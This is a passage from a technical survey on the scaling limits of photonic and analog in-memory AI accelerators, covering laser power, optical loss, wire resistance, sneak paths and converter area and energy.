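This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, because researchers disagree about how clearly the levels must be separated. Tsakyridis and colleagues' criterion requires about six times as much light. Tait (2021), in *Quantifying power use in silicon photonic neural networks*, also requires distortion to stay below the noise, which raises the minimum at 8 bits to 3.9 picojoules, over 400 times the simple estimate.

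Photons are needed for each sum rather than each multiplication, so very long sums can use less than one photon per multiplication. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) demonstrates this with light from a display and a detector sensitive enough to resolve single photons. With an average of one photon per thousand multiplications, the error in the sum was about 6%, mostly from shot noise.

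Because the mesh loses light, the source must emit many more photons than the detector needs. If one input of the 64 by 64 mesh had to deliver all 65,536 photons to a detector by itself, it would have to send 131 million photons per clock cycle, or 17 milliwatts at 1 GHz. In the 128 by 128 mesh, it would need about 1 watt.

Ordinary detectors need more light than the shot-noise minimum because the amplifier that boosts the photodetector's tiny current adds its own noise, even in darkness. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume amplifier noise equivalent to 0.4 microamperes at 1 GHz. With their photodetectors, that equals about 3,500 photons per tick, compared with shot noise of 256 photons on a pulse of 65,536. Keeping 256 levels one noise width apart then takes about 890,000 photons, nearly 14 times the shot-noise minimum. Because amplifier noise is the same at any signal brightness,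 each extra bit only doubles the light required. The laser-power formula that Zhu and colleagues use has the same factor of two per output bit.

Shot noise can become a tighter limit than thermal noise at high precision. In Tait's calculation, a receiver matched to its input rate needs 6.5 femtojoules of light at 4 bits because of thermal noise, and only 1.5 because of shot noise. At 6 bits, it needs 52 femtojoules because of thermal noise and 96 because of shot noise. With a standard 50-ohm receiver at 1 GHz, thermal noise still dominates at 6 bits. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) finds that the signal is far above shot noise at a few picojoules per neuron, and that shot noise starts to matter near 1 femtojoule.

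More laser power does not help against laser flicker, since the flicker grows with the signal. By Tait's strict measure, a typical laser supports at most 7.5 bits at 1 GHz, and 8 bits only at input rates up to 0.41 GHz. Giving each channel its own laser helps somewhat because the fluctuations partly cancel. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) puts the usual limit for analog optical computing at 4 to 8 bits, counting laser noise, shot noise and thermal drift.

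### From the detector back to the laser

*On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026) points out that, for a given choice of components, the size of the circuit affects precision only through the light that reaches the detector. The laser can compensate for a larger matrix until it runs out of power. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues calculate the power needed for each input as

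P = 0.97 · S / (T · r · w · √N)

*S* is the change in light that must be detected, *r* is the usable range of the input modulator (0.3), and *w* is the difference between a weight's highest and lowest transmission. The √*N* appears because the products in a sum have random signs and partly cancel, so a typical sum grows as √*N* rather than *N*.

The calculation uses an *S* of about 50 times the receiver noise, for accuracy comparable to a digital system with 4-bit weights. At 1 GHz, that is 22 microwatts, with an uncertainty of about 50%. For the 64 by 64 mesh with weights that open and close fully (*w* = 1), the formula gives 18 milliwatts per input. The other results at 1 GHz use the same assumptions.

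| Core | Laser power per input, 64 × 64 | Laser power per input, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|
| MZI mesh with heaters, 0.23 dB per splitter | 18 mW | 740 mW |
| Crossbar with silicon attenuators (*w* = 0.83) | 44 mW | 124 mW |
| Crossbar with phase-change absorbers (*w* = 0.26) | 140 mW | 395 mW |

On-chip lasers typically deliver up to about 100 milliwatts. The 64 by 64 mesh can operate within that limit, but the 128 by 128 mesh needs more than seven times as much power. At 100 milliwatts, the calculated maximum sizes are about 93 by 93 for the mesh, 111 by 111 for crossbars with silicon attenuators, and 51 by 51 for crossbars with phase-change absorbers.

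Running the core faster reduces the maximum matrix size. At 10 GHz, the receiver needs 83 microwatts instead of 22, which reduces the mesh to about 70 by 70 and the attenuator crossbar to about 46 by 46. Throughput still rises despite the smaller matrices, more than fivefold for the mesh but only about 70% for the crossbar.

Lasers draw much more electrical power than they deliver as light. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume that a laser turns 9% of its electricity into usable light. *Scaling Up Silicon Photonic-based Accelerators* (Al-Qadasi, Chrostowski and colleagues, 2021) gives 1 to 10% for commercial lasers. Lasers on pure indium phosphide chips reach around 35%, but they lose much of that advantage when manufacturers attach them to silicon. At 9% efficiency, the lasers of the 64 by 64 mesh draw about 13 watts for 8 TOPS. Those of the 128 by 128 mesh would draw more than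 a kilowatt for 33 TOPS, not counting its heaters, while an H100 draws 700 watts for 1,979 TOPS.

Researchers disagree about how laser energy scales in a core with little loss. Tsakyridis and colleagues argue that laser energy per MAC can fall as 1/*N* because a neural network needs no more precision in its outputs than in its inputs. The full sum of 64 four-bit numbers takes 10 bits, but the next layer needs only 4, so the lasers can be dimmer. Tait objects that this works only when all inputs are identical, which makes the multiplication trivial. Different inputs partly cancel, so the useful signal shrinks as the matrix grows. In the worst case, only one input is active, and its light must still be divided among all the outputs. Tait therefore budgets for total laser power that grows with *N*², which means the minimum energy per MAC stays fixed as the matrix grows. Tait's argument is stronger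 for a general-purpose machine, which has to handle any inputs. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume random signs, which falls between these two positions.

Designers can also try to recover the lost light or need less of it. *SKYLIGHT* evaluates a core with optical amplifiers after every 128 columns and finds that the amplifiers' electricity use and noise then become the problem. Al-Qadasi and colleagues conclude that such an amplifier always worsens overall energy efficiency. Avalanche photodetectors, which multiply the current before it reaches the electronic amplifier, reduce the effect of thermal noise but make shot noise worse. Some designs in *Scaling Photonic Tensor Cores with Unary and Homodyne Designs* (2026) send numbers as long streams of single bits. The detector then only has to distinguish light from dark, but an 8-bit number can take up to 256 clock ticks, so the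 core loses much of its throughput.

### Microrings run out of colours

A microring bank loses less light than a crossbar. Its inputs travel together on different wavelengths, so combining them avoids the crossbar's second factor of *N* in loss. With ideal passive parts, a 100 by 100 bank would need only about 1 milliwatt per input at 1 GHz. The bank's size is limited by the number of wavelengths that fit.

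A ring responds to a series of evenly spaced frequencies, and the gap between them is its free spectral range (FSR). All the inputs have to fit into one such gap, or a ring would act on two of them at once. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues write the condition as

FSR ≥ N · M · f

where *M* is the ratio of resonance width to signal width, about 10. This is the condition behind the earlier limit of 100 inputs at 1 GHz.

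Measurements support the trade-off between signal bandwidth and channel count. Blow, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024), in *Radio-Frequency Linear Analysis and Optimization of Silicon Photonic Neural Networks*, broadened the resonances of 11.3-micrometre rings to 43.37 GHz. The rings then weighted signals up to 4.7 GHz, about a ninth of the resonance width, before the response fell by half. Earlier rings with resonances 9.7 GHz wide reached only hundreds of megahertz. The broad rings have a free spectral range of 1.07 THz, which at 43.37 GHz per channel leaves room for at most 24 channels. That figure is a projection, because the bank had only four rings and was tested with a single laser on one wavelength.

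Higher published channel counts assume narrower resonances or wider free spectral ranges. Al-Qadasi and colleagues cite 62 channels for a 50-nanometre window, and calculated counts of 108 and 148 for rings whose free spectral range is 368 and 540 times the resonance width. At a ratio of 368, a ring with a free spectral range of 1.07 THz would have a resonance only 2.9 GHz wide, so by the rule above it could weight signals of just 0.29 GHz. The channel count more than quadruples, but the input rate falls to about a sixteenth.

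Gratings built into the rings can suppress the repeated resonances and remove the limit set by the free spectral range. The next limit is the width of the C-band, the range of infrared light that most telecom equipment uses. It spans about 4 terahertz, enough for 400 channels at 1 GHz or 40 at 10 GHz. Raising the laser power also helps rings less than other circuits, because light builds up as it circulates and, as Blow and colleagues note, causes extra loss at high power.

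### Errors that add up along the way

In a crossbar or a ring bank, the light from one input passes through one weight on its way to each output, so a badly made weight spoils one product. In a mesh, the light passes through dozens of interferometers, each of which affects many products.

If each stage of a 128 by 128 mesh has a phase error of 0.01 radians, slightly less than one 8-bit step, random errors add up to about 0.11 radians, or nine steps, along a path of 128 stages. If the errors all go in the same direction, because the waveguides are slightly too wide across the whole chip, they add up to 1.3 radians. Calibration can correct much of this, but not all of it. For example, an interferometer whose two couplers both split light 52 to 48 instead of 50 to 50 still lets 0.16% of the light through one of its outputs when that output is closed as far as possible. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann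 and colleagues name fabrication errors as the main limit on large meshes and add that the known correction schemes reduce efficiency.

Small cores are also less likely to contain a defective weight. If one weight in 10,000 were defective, 99.8% of 4 by 4 cores would have no defects, but only 19% of 128 by 128 cores would. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* gives manufacturing yield as one reason for building its accelerator from 4 by 4 cores.

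### Why the published maxima disagree

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues list maximum sizes of about 100 by 100 for microring banks and crossbars, and 800 by 800 for MZI meshes. The mesh figure looks impossible compared with the 93 by 93 calculated above. At 0.23 dB per splitter, an 800 by 800 mesh would lose 213 dB, more than any laser could make up for.

The study gives no splitter loss for the 800 by 800 mesh, but by its formula each splitter may lose only about 0.02 dB if the mesh is to stay within 100 milliwatts per input at 1 GHz. That is less than a tenth of the loss the study uses for heaters. Al-Qadasi and colleagues take 0.01 dB as the loss of a very good coupler, so the two couplers in an interferometer would use up the entire allowance and leave nothing for the phase shifter. With the 2,000 µm² heater cells, the mesh would also cover 1,280 mm², more than a lithography machine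 can print in one exposure. According to a footnote in the study, chip size and fabrication errors eventually limit the mesh.

Al-Qadasi and colleagues find far smaller maximum sizes, about 35 by 35 for a mesh and 85 by 85 for microrings, even though they require only 1 bit of precision. They assume a 10-milliwatt laser, an input rate of 10 GHz, and fast phase shifters that lose 1 dB per millimetre in arms half a millimetre long, so the mesh limit is based on a loss of about 0.5 dB per stage. At higher precision, the matrices would have to be even smaller.

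*Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* is more cautious still, assuming a loss of 0.2 to 0.5 dB per stage and a practical budget of 15 to 20 dB between laser and detector. A 16 by 16 mesh loses about 6.5 dB inside and another 12 dB when the inputs are divided among 16 cores, which uses nearly all of the budget. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues allow over 36 dB between a 100-milliwatt laser and a 22-microwatt signal. Much of the gap between the two studies therefore comes from the assumed light source and receiver.

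Built chips fall near the lower and middle estimates. Feldmann and colleagues fabricated a 16 by 16 crossbar but used a 9 by 4 matrix for their image-processing test. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) lists two much larger processors, one with a 64 by 64 core that runs at up to 1 GHz and one with four 128 by 128 cores, made by the American company Lightmatter. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues report that light in the Lightmatter processor only carries the inputs to the detectors, where electronics applies the weights, although the 2025 paper describes the processor as a network of MZIs. The light avoids the long chain of splitters that would make a 128 by 128 mesh so lossy, so the chip is not evidence that such a mesh can work.

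## Wire resistance and leakage paths in analog memory arrays

Wire resistance limits the size of analog memory arrays, much as optical loss limits the size of photonic ones. Each cell on a shared wire adds current, and the wire's resistance reduces the voltage that reaches the cells. The resulting error grows with the size of the array.

### How an array multiplies and adds

An analog array has a memory cell at each crossing of its row and column wires. Each cell multiplies using Ohm's law, as described earlier, and each column adds the results using Kirchhoff's current law. Current can't pile up at a junction, so the currents from all the cells in a column combine and flow to its end, where a circuit holds the wire at zero volts and measures the total.

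For negative weights, two columns can work as a pair. Take inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts, with conductances of 50 and 20 microsiemens (µS) in the first column and 10 and 40 in the second:

50 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 12 microamperes
10 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 6 microamperes

Subtracting the second current from the first leaves 6 microamperes. The pair therefore acts as one column with weights of +40 and −20 µS, which would output 8 − 2 = 6 microamperes.

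### Voltage lost along a column

IR drop is the voltage lost along a wire, equal to the current (I) times the resistance (R). Chen and Indiveri (2024), in *Scaling Effects of Transistor Leakage Current and IR Drop*, estimate about 2.5 ohms of wire resistance between neighbouring cells in a 22 nm process. If a column has 256 cells of 1 µS each and every input is 0.2 volts, each cell should pass 0.2 microamperes and the column should deliver 51.2 microamperes.

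The stretch of wire nearest the output carries the current of all 256 cells, the next one carries the current of 255, and so on. The voltage lost between the farthest cell and the output is

2.5 ohms × 0.2 µA × (256 + 255 + … + 1) = 16.4 millivolts

or 8% of the input. Cells nearer the output lose less, and the column's total comes out about 5% too low. That is 13 steps of an 8-bit output.

With 1,024 cells, the same sum gives 262 millivolts, more than the inputs supply. The sum is too high because the cells draw less current as their voltage falls. When the circuit is solved with the reduced currents, the farthest cell gets 76 millivolts and the total is 43% too low. The table repeats the calculation for other conductances, again with equal cells and every input on.

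| Conductance of each cell | Signal lost with 256 cells | Signal lost with 1,024 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 µS (10 megaohms) | 0.5% | 8% |
| 1 µS (1 megaohm) | 5% | 43% |
| 10 µS (100 kilohms) | 33% | 80% |
| 100 µS (10 kilohms) | 75% | 94% |

The loss depends on the inputs and weights, so the circuit cannot correct it by multiplying every output by the same factor, as it could with a constant loss. For example, if transistors disconnect the cells whose input is zero, switching off half the inputs cuts the 5% loss to under 3%.

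The rows have resistance too. For an *N* by *N* array without transistors, Lepri, Glukhov and colleagues, in *Compact modeling and mitigation of parasitics in crosspoint accelerators of neural networks*, estimate the average error as

ε = 0.67rGN² / (1 + 0.67rGN²)

where *r* is the wire resistance per cell and *G* the average conductance. Because *N* is squared, halving the conductance allows only 41% more rows and columns for the same error.

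Wire resistance causes more error in larger arrays, while random differences between cells cause less because they partly average out in a longer sum. The combined error is therefore smallest at a particular array size. With 3 ohms of wire resistance per cell, that size is about 11 by 11 for Lepri and colleagues' resistive cells and 21 by 21 for their phase-change cells, according to their formula. Working arrays are much larger. The formula assumes that half the cells are in their high-conductance state, which poorly describes a trained neural network.

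### Accuracy against array size

Most weights in a trained network are close to zero. In paired cells, a weight of zero sets both conductances to their minimum, so very little current flows. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (2021) simulates ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, on arrays of up to 1,152 rows. With 8-bit weights, the average conductance is under 2% of the maximum. Wire resistance also lowers the currents in both columns of a pair, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the error.

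Together these effects make paired cells over 100 times less sensitive to wire resistance than a scheme that shifts all weights to positive values and subtracts a constant afterwards. The loss of accuracy is negligible if the wire between two cells has at most 1/100,000 of the lowest cell resistance. With 2.5 ohms of wire, this condition is met when every cell has a resistance of at least 250 kilohms, or a conductance of at most 4 µS.

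Other matrices lose more accuracy in large arrays. Tatidis, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform*, simulated this transform, which is used in radio receivers. Its weights follow sines and cosines, so relatively few are near zero. Going from arrays of 64 by 64 to 1,024 by 1,024 lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 20 dB. Resistive cells of up to 25 µS needed 64 by 64 arrays to keep the ratio above 20 dB, the point at which noise is a tenth of the signal. With ferroelectric cells of about 1/20,000 of that conductance, the ratio fell little in arrays up to 256 by 256.

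The ferroelectric cells also lost more than 20 dB by 1,024, which Tatidis and colleagues attribute to IR drop. But Lepri and colleagues' formula gives an error of only about 0.2% for such cells with 2.5 ohms of wire resistance, which seems too small to explain the loss. The simulated wires may have had much more resistance, or something else may have contributed.

### Sneak paths and the transistor that stops them

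In a grid without transistors, current can also flow through cells that aren't being read, along routes called sneak paths. Suppose a circuit reads a 1-megaohm cell by applying a voltage to its row and measuring the current in its column. If that cell forms a rectangle with three 10-kilohm cells, some current reaches the same column through those three in series. Their combined resistance is only 30 kilohms, so the circuit measures 29 kilohms instead of 1 megaohm. *Current Should Not Sneak* (2026) describes how this pattern can turn a stored 0 into a 1. According to *Ternary Memristive Logic* (2026), sneak paths are the main source of reading errors in grids of more than about 100 cells (10 by 10).

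Sneak paths matter more when an operator programs or checks one cell at a time than during multiplication, when the circuit drives every row and holds all the columns at one voltage. A transistor in series with each cell prevents this problem, because the switched-off transistors in the other rows block the sneak paths. The transistor also limits the current during programming, which gives finer control over the cell's final conductance.

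The transistor takes much more area than the memory element. A cell without a transistor needs only 4*F*², where *F* is the smallest feature the process can print, or about 0.002 µm² at 22 nm. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Expands 22FFL With Production-Ready RRAM and MRAM on FinFET* lists Intel's 22 nm resistive memory cell at 0.0486 µm², 25 times as much. A 130 nm cell in *Fully-Binarized, Parallel, RRAM-based Computing Primitive for In-Memory Similarity Search* (2022) takes 30*F*², or 0.5 µm².

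Each cell's transistor must be large enough to program it. Chen, Storelli and colleagues (2026), in *OTTER*, built an array of only 15 by 15 resistive cells on a 28 nm chip, using transistors rated for 3.3 volts. A weak transistor takes up so much of the voltage that the cell may fail to return to its low-conductance state, while a strong one makes it harder to set intermediate values. The team therefore gave each cell two transistors, with channel width-to-length ratios of 10 and 2.

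### Why chips stop between 256 and 1,024

*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos et al., 2026) presents a flash-based chip made by IBM and Micron and compares it with earlier ones. The areas below are each chip's memory area divided by its number of weights. The error is the standard deviation of the outputs from their correct values, as a share of the largest output.

| Memory | Logic process | Array size | Memory area per weight | Error |
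|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D NAND flash | 14 nm | 512 × 256 | 0.01 µm² | 4.1% |
| NOR flash | 40 nm | 1,024 × 1,024 | 1.2 µm² | not given |
| Phase change, first IBM chip | 14 nm | 512 × 512 | 7 µm² | 7.4% |
| Phase change, second IBM chip | 14 nm | 256 × 256 | 8 µm² | 2.7% |
| Resistive (RRAM) | 65 nm | 256 × 64 | 16 µm² | about 7% |

Even the largest of these cells is over 50 times smaller than the 900 µm² assumed earlier for a microring weight. But analog arrays are much slower. The chips in the table take between 133 nanoseconds and 9.6 microseconds to multiply one vector by a matrix, while an optical core at 1 GHz accepts a new vector every nanosecond.

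Each weight takes up far more area than a single memory cell, partly because weights need extra cells. The 256 by 256 phase-change array in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) uses four memory cells and eight transistors per weight, with two cells for each sign. Spreading a weight over the two cells for a sign reduces the programming error, but the error still grows over time as the conductances drift. The NAND chip also uses four cells per weight, to handle positive and negative inputs as well as weights. Each cell has 16 target levels, but the measured error corresponds to a precision of only 3 to 4 bits.

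Designers can also split the bits of one weight among several cells. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* finds that this improves the signal-to-noise ratio by at most a factor of 1.7 when the errors are the same at every conductance, and describes the benefit as small for the extra area.

Designers have a reason to build large arrays because these spread the overhead of the converters over more MACs. At array sizes below about 256, converters take up too much of the chip. Above about 1,024, even cells of 0.1 µS lose a sizeable share of the signal when all are on. Flash suits the upper end because its cells can work at very low currents. Larger arrays are expected to have larger errors, and the two IBM phase-change chips fit this pattern, but they also differ in other ways. The small resistive array has about the same error as the 512 by 512 array.

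A chip may add up fewer rows at once than its array contains. Le Gallo and colleagues note that some designs with one bit per cell activate as few as four rows at a time to keep the signal clean.

### Remedies and their price

Lower conductance is the most direct remedy, but small currents take longer to read. At 2% read noise, Tatidis and colleagues calculate read times of 19.9 nanoseconds for the ferroelectric cell and 0.14 nanoseconds for the resistive one. The difference hardly matters in their design because the converters take about 150 nanoseconds.

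Leakage is harder to avoid. In Chen and Indiveri's model, each switched-off transistor leaks 40 picoamperes, so a column of 1,024 leaks 41 nanoamperes, twice the current through a 10-megaohm cell at 0.2 volts. They recommend cells whose low-resistance state is between 20 and 150 kilohms, but their calculation is for reading one cell at a time. During a multiplication, the wire carries the currents of many cells, which makes IR drop worse and leakage relatively less important, so the best resistance is higher.

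Splitting a 1,024 by 1,024 array into sixteen 256 by 256 arrays reduces the loss for 1 µS cells from 43% to 5%, but it raises the number of column outputs from 1,024 to 4,096, and digital circuits have to add four partial sums for each result. *NIMA* proposes a dedicated accumulator at the edge of each array to add them. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) suggests connecting the array to its inputs and outputs with more wires. For example, reading a column from both ends makes each half behave like a column half as long, which cuts a small loss to about a quarter of its original value.

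Lepri and colleagues average the outputs of two, four or eight copies of an array, arranged so that a weight far from the output in one copy is close to it in another. In a simulation of handwritten-digit recognition, copying raised accuracy from 72.7% to 94.9%, compared with 96.9% in software. Even two copies double the memory area. Choosing where to place each weight takes less area. *MDM* (2025) shows that the error of a single active cell grows in proportion to its distance along the wires, so the most conductive cells belong near the inputs and outputs.

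Developers can also compensate by simulating the array's errors during training, so that the network learns weights that still work. According to *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory* (2025), this can ideally recover all the accuracy lost to predictable errors. But IR drop depends on each cell's position and on how many weights are zero, and simulating it repeatedly can slow training severely, according to *A fast injection and low overhead compensation method for IR drop*. This would make a large language model considerably more expensive to train.

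Capacitors avoid the steady current. Each cell stores its product as charge, and the circuit then connects all the capacitors in a column. The charge spreads until the capacitors share one voltage, which represents the sum. Wire resistance only delays this process. *A 64-Tile 2.4-Mb In-Memory-Computing CNN Accelerator Employing Charge-Domain Compute* (Valavi, Ramadge and colleagues, 2019) describes a 65 nm chip that uses this method. Each cell has eight transistors with a metal capacitor above them and takes 1.8 times the area of a standard digital memory cell, but holds only one bit.

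Ferroelectric capacitors could be much smaller. *FCDC* (2026) models a 256 by 256 array of 0.0025 µm² cells, where the wires add less than 0.1 picoseconds to a 5-nanosecond read. The array would cover less than 0.1% of its tile, and converters, drivers and control circuits would take up the rest.

Stacking cells in layers fits more of them above the same area, which is why the NAND chip needs so little area per weight. Its error stays fairly constant across the 48 layers that Narayanan and colleagues tested. However, only one layer of an array computes at a time, so stacking increases the number of stored weights but not the speed.

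*3-D Crosspoint (3DXP) Memory Arrays With Subthreshold Operation* (Carletti, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) describes a stackable array in which a thin switching layer replaces the transistor and each cell passes only about 100 nanoamperes. In simulations of a small digit-recognition network, IR drop reduced accuracy by less than 0.1% at every array size from 32 by 32 to 512 by 512, with line resistances up to 20 ohms. The hardware test used 4 by 4 arrays. Readings of the same cell varied by about 15%, and at the measured rate of drift, a conductive cell would lose 42% of its current between one second and 12 days after programming.

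### What changes on an older process

Older processes have wider wires, and *Evaluating the Scalability of Binary and Ternary CNN Workloads* (2025) lists rising wire resistance as a problem of newer processes. Lepri and colleagues add that below about 50 nm, electrons scatter more off the metal's surfaces, which also raises its resistivity. According to Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, a wire along 256 digital memory cells has a resistance of under 50 ohms at 28 nm and over 1,000 ohms at 7 nm.

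The 28 nm wire resistance is less than 0.2 ohms per cell, compared with Chen and Indiveri's 2.5 ohms at 22 nm. The small difference in process can't explain that gap, so the choice of metal layer and cell layout must matter a great deal. At 0.2 ohms, the column of 1,024 cells, each at 1 µS, would lose about 6% of its signal instead of 43%. Transistor leakage is also lower on older processes.

The main drawback of an older process is that it takes more area. A cell of 30*F*² is over 20 times as large at 130 nm as at 28 nm, and the wires between cells are longer, which offsets some of the benefit of their being wider. The difference in area is often smaller in practice because the transistors must be large enough to handle programming voltages on any process. The 40 nm NOR flash chip needs about one-seventh as much memory area per weight as the 14 nm phase-change chips. The digital adders and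 controllers around an array still take up more area on an older process, as any other logic does.

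## Area and power of the converters between analog and digital

Photonic and analog chips need converters because the rest of the machine is digital. Digital circuits add the partial sums from several arrays, apply the activation function between layers and store the results for the next layer. Rounding to digital levels also limits how much noise builds up from layer to layer.

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume the following areas for the parts at the edge of a photonic core.

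| Part, one per input or output | Area at 1 GHz | Area at 10 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| DAC | 0.04 mm² | 0.05 mm² |
| Laser | 0.10 mm² | 0.10 mm² |
| Modulator | 0.04 mm² | 0.04 mm² |
| Photodetector | 0.01 mm² | 0.01 mm² |
| Amplifier | 0.08 mm² | 0.08 mm² |
| ADC | 0.06 mm² | 0.18 mm² |
| Total | 0.33 mm² | 0.46 mm² |

The weights of a 64 by 64 mesh with 2,000 µm² heater cells cover 8.2 mm². At 10 GHz, the DACs and ADCs alone cover 14.7 mm², and all the parts in the table cover 29 mm². Adding these parts to the weights lowers the compute density from the ceiling of 10 TOPS/mm² to 2.2 TOPS/mm², slightly below the H100's. A larger mesh would spread these parts over more weights, but the weights would take up half the area only at about 230 rows, and laser power limits this mesh to about 70 rows at 10 GHz.

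The share of area taken by analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) varies widely among published electronic arrays. *Memory Is All You Need* (2024), a survey, cites one resistive-memory design in which ADCs take up to 30% of the area and another in which they take 81%. *CADC* (2025) reports 14.9% for a 65 nm layout with 256 four-bit ADCs. The share depends mostly on how many bits each ADC resolves and how many columns use it.

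### From 24 bits to 8

The product of two 8-bit numbers can take 16 bits, just as the product of two 2-digit numbers can have 4 digits. Adding two such products can take one more bit, adding four can take two more, and adding *N* can take log₂ *N* more. An exact sum therefore needs

b_out = b_in + b_w + log₂ *N*

bits, where b_in is the number of input bits and b_w the number of weight bits. With 8-bit operands and *N* = 256, that is 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 bits, or 16.8 million levels. Demirkiran, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *A blueprint for precise and fault-tolerant analog neural networks*, subtract one bit for signed numbers, because the product needs only one sign. Audio equipment uses 24-bit converters, but they run thousands of times too slowly for this job.

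Designers therefore round the sum. Keeping only the top 8 bits leaves most of the levels almost unused, because sums near the maximum almost never occur. If the inputs and weights are uniformly random numbers between −1 and 1, a sum of 256 products can range from −256 to 256, but its standard deviation is only √256/3 = 5.3. A converter that covers the whole range in 256 steps has steps of 2. About 95% of the sums fall on just 11 levels, and the average rounding error is 12% of the average magnitude of the sum.

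Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues calculate that an 8-bit converter should cover 3.1 standard deviations on each side of zero and clip values outside that range. In the example, this range shrinks the steps to 0.13 and reduces the error to 0.83%, even though the output has 16 bits fewer than the exact sum.

Values in real networks are less regular than random numbers. Demirkiran and colleagues simulated converters of 2 to 8 bits and found that longer sums need more output bits to maintain accuracy. ResNet-50 lost accuracy at shorter sums than a small network for handwritten digits did. In *CADC*'s simulations of four networks on 256 by 256 arrays, rounding by the ADCs reduced accuracy by 0.05 to 1.08 percentage points at the highest resolution used.

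*Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst, 2024) uses a stricter rule for converter resolution, which adds half of log₂ *N* to the number of input bits, where *N* is the number of rows. The logarithm is halved because typical sums grow as √*N*. For 8-bit inputs and 256 rows, the rule gives 12 bits.

### What another bit costs in energy

Zhu and colleagues calculate converter power as

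P = F · 2^b · f

where *F* is the energy per level, *b* the number of bits and *f* the sampling rate. Each added bit doubles the power. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put *F* for an ADC at 15 femtojoules at 1 GHz and 50 at 10 GHz, because very fast converters are less efficient. An 8-bit ADC then draws 3.8 milliwatts at 1 GHz and 128 milliwatts at 10 GHz, so ten times the speed takes 33 times the power.

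Murmann (2010) points out in *Trends in Low-Power, Digitally Assisted A/D Conversion* that the doubling of energy with each extra bit has only empirical support. If thermal noise is the only limit, each extra bit quadruples the energy, because it halves the gap between levels and the noise voltage has to halve too. That takes a capacitor four times as large, which needs four times the energy to charge. In Murmann's survey of converters from 1997 to 2009, this limit applied only above a signal-to-noise ratio of about 75 dB, or 12 bits.

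Sun and colleagues' formula covers low and high precision:

E = (k₁b + k₂4^b) · V²

At 28 nm, k₁ is 100 femtofarads, k₂ is 1 attofarad and the supply voltage *V* is 0.9 volts. The second term exceeds the first from about 10 bits. A conversion takes 0.70 picojoules at 8 bits, 14.6 picojoules at 12 bits and 230 microjoules at 24 bits. Reading a single column a million times a second at 24 bits would draw 230 watts.

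Papers on analog computing often quote a fourfold increase in converter energy for every added bit, which exaggerates the benefit of going below 8 bits. Going from 8 bits to 6 would save 94% of the energy if each bit quadrupled it, and 75% if each bit doubled it. Sun and colleagues' formula gives a saving of only 30%.

### Flash, successive approximation and counting

ADCs differ in how they find the level that matches a voltage.

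| Type | Method | Steps for 8 bits | Effect of one more bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Compares the voltage with every threshold at once | 1 | Twice as many comparators |
| Successive approximation (SAR) | Halves the remaining range at each step | 8 | One more step and usually a larger set of capacitors |
| Time-based | Counts clock ticks, for example until a rising voltage reaches the signal | up to 256 | Twice as many ticks |

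An 8-bit flash converter needs 255 comparators, too many to fit beside every column of an array, while a SAR converter needs only one. The SAR converter works like a balance scale, adding weights of 128, 64, 32 and so on in turn and keeping or removing each one. Sun and colleagues describe it as the most common type in analog arrays because it is small and uses little energy. According to *PICO-RAM* (2024), time-based converters are compact and shrink well in newer processes, but their energy grows in proportion to the number of levels.

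Some designs use memory arrays as part of the converter. The 65 nm test chip in *Memory-Immersed Collaborative Digitization for Area-Efficient Compute-in-Memory Deep Learning* (2023) uses a neighbouring array's capacitance in place of a SAR converter's capacitors. This saves area, but the neighbouring array cannot multiply while it is being used for a conversion.

Surveys give no single rule for how a converter's area grows with its number of bits. Demirkiran and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which each added bit increases the area by about 41% across all converter types, and by 8% to 110% depending on the type. Sun and colleagues' formula for SAR converters gives an increase of 84% per bit and an area of 2,085 µm² for 8 bits at 28 nm.

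Andrulis, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design*, fitted a formula to Murmann's collection of published converters:

area in µm² = 21.1 · node · f^0.2 · E^0.3

with the node in nanometres, *f* in conversions per second and *E* in picojoules per conversion. For an 8-bit converter at 28 nm and 1 GHz, it gives 0.056 mm², close to the 0.06 mm² that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume. For the slower converter in Sun and colleagues' model, it gives about 18,700 µm², nine times their own figure. Published areas vary by orders of magnitude, and Andrulis and colleagues scale their results down to match the smallest 10% of converters. Sun and colleagues' figure is therefore achievable but well below average.

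### What newer processes did for converters

The energy of a simple logic gate fell 325-fold between 0.5 micrometre and 65 nm processes, from 1.3 picojoules to 4 femtojoules. Murmann calculates that this improvement took 12 years, during which the energy of an analog-to-digital conversion fell 64-fold.

That average combines two very different trends. Above 75 dB, where thermal noise sets the limit, energy halved only every 4.4 years, a reduction of about 7-fold in 12 years. Below 75 dB, it halved every 1.7 years, a reduction of about 130-fold over the same period. The 8-bit converters in AI chips belong to the second group, but even they gained less than half as much as logic.

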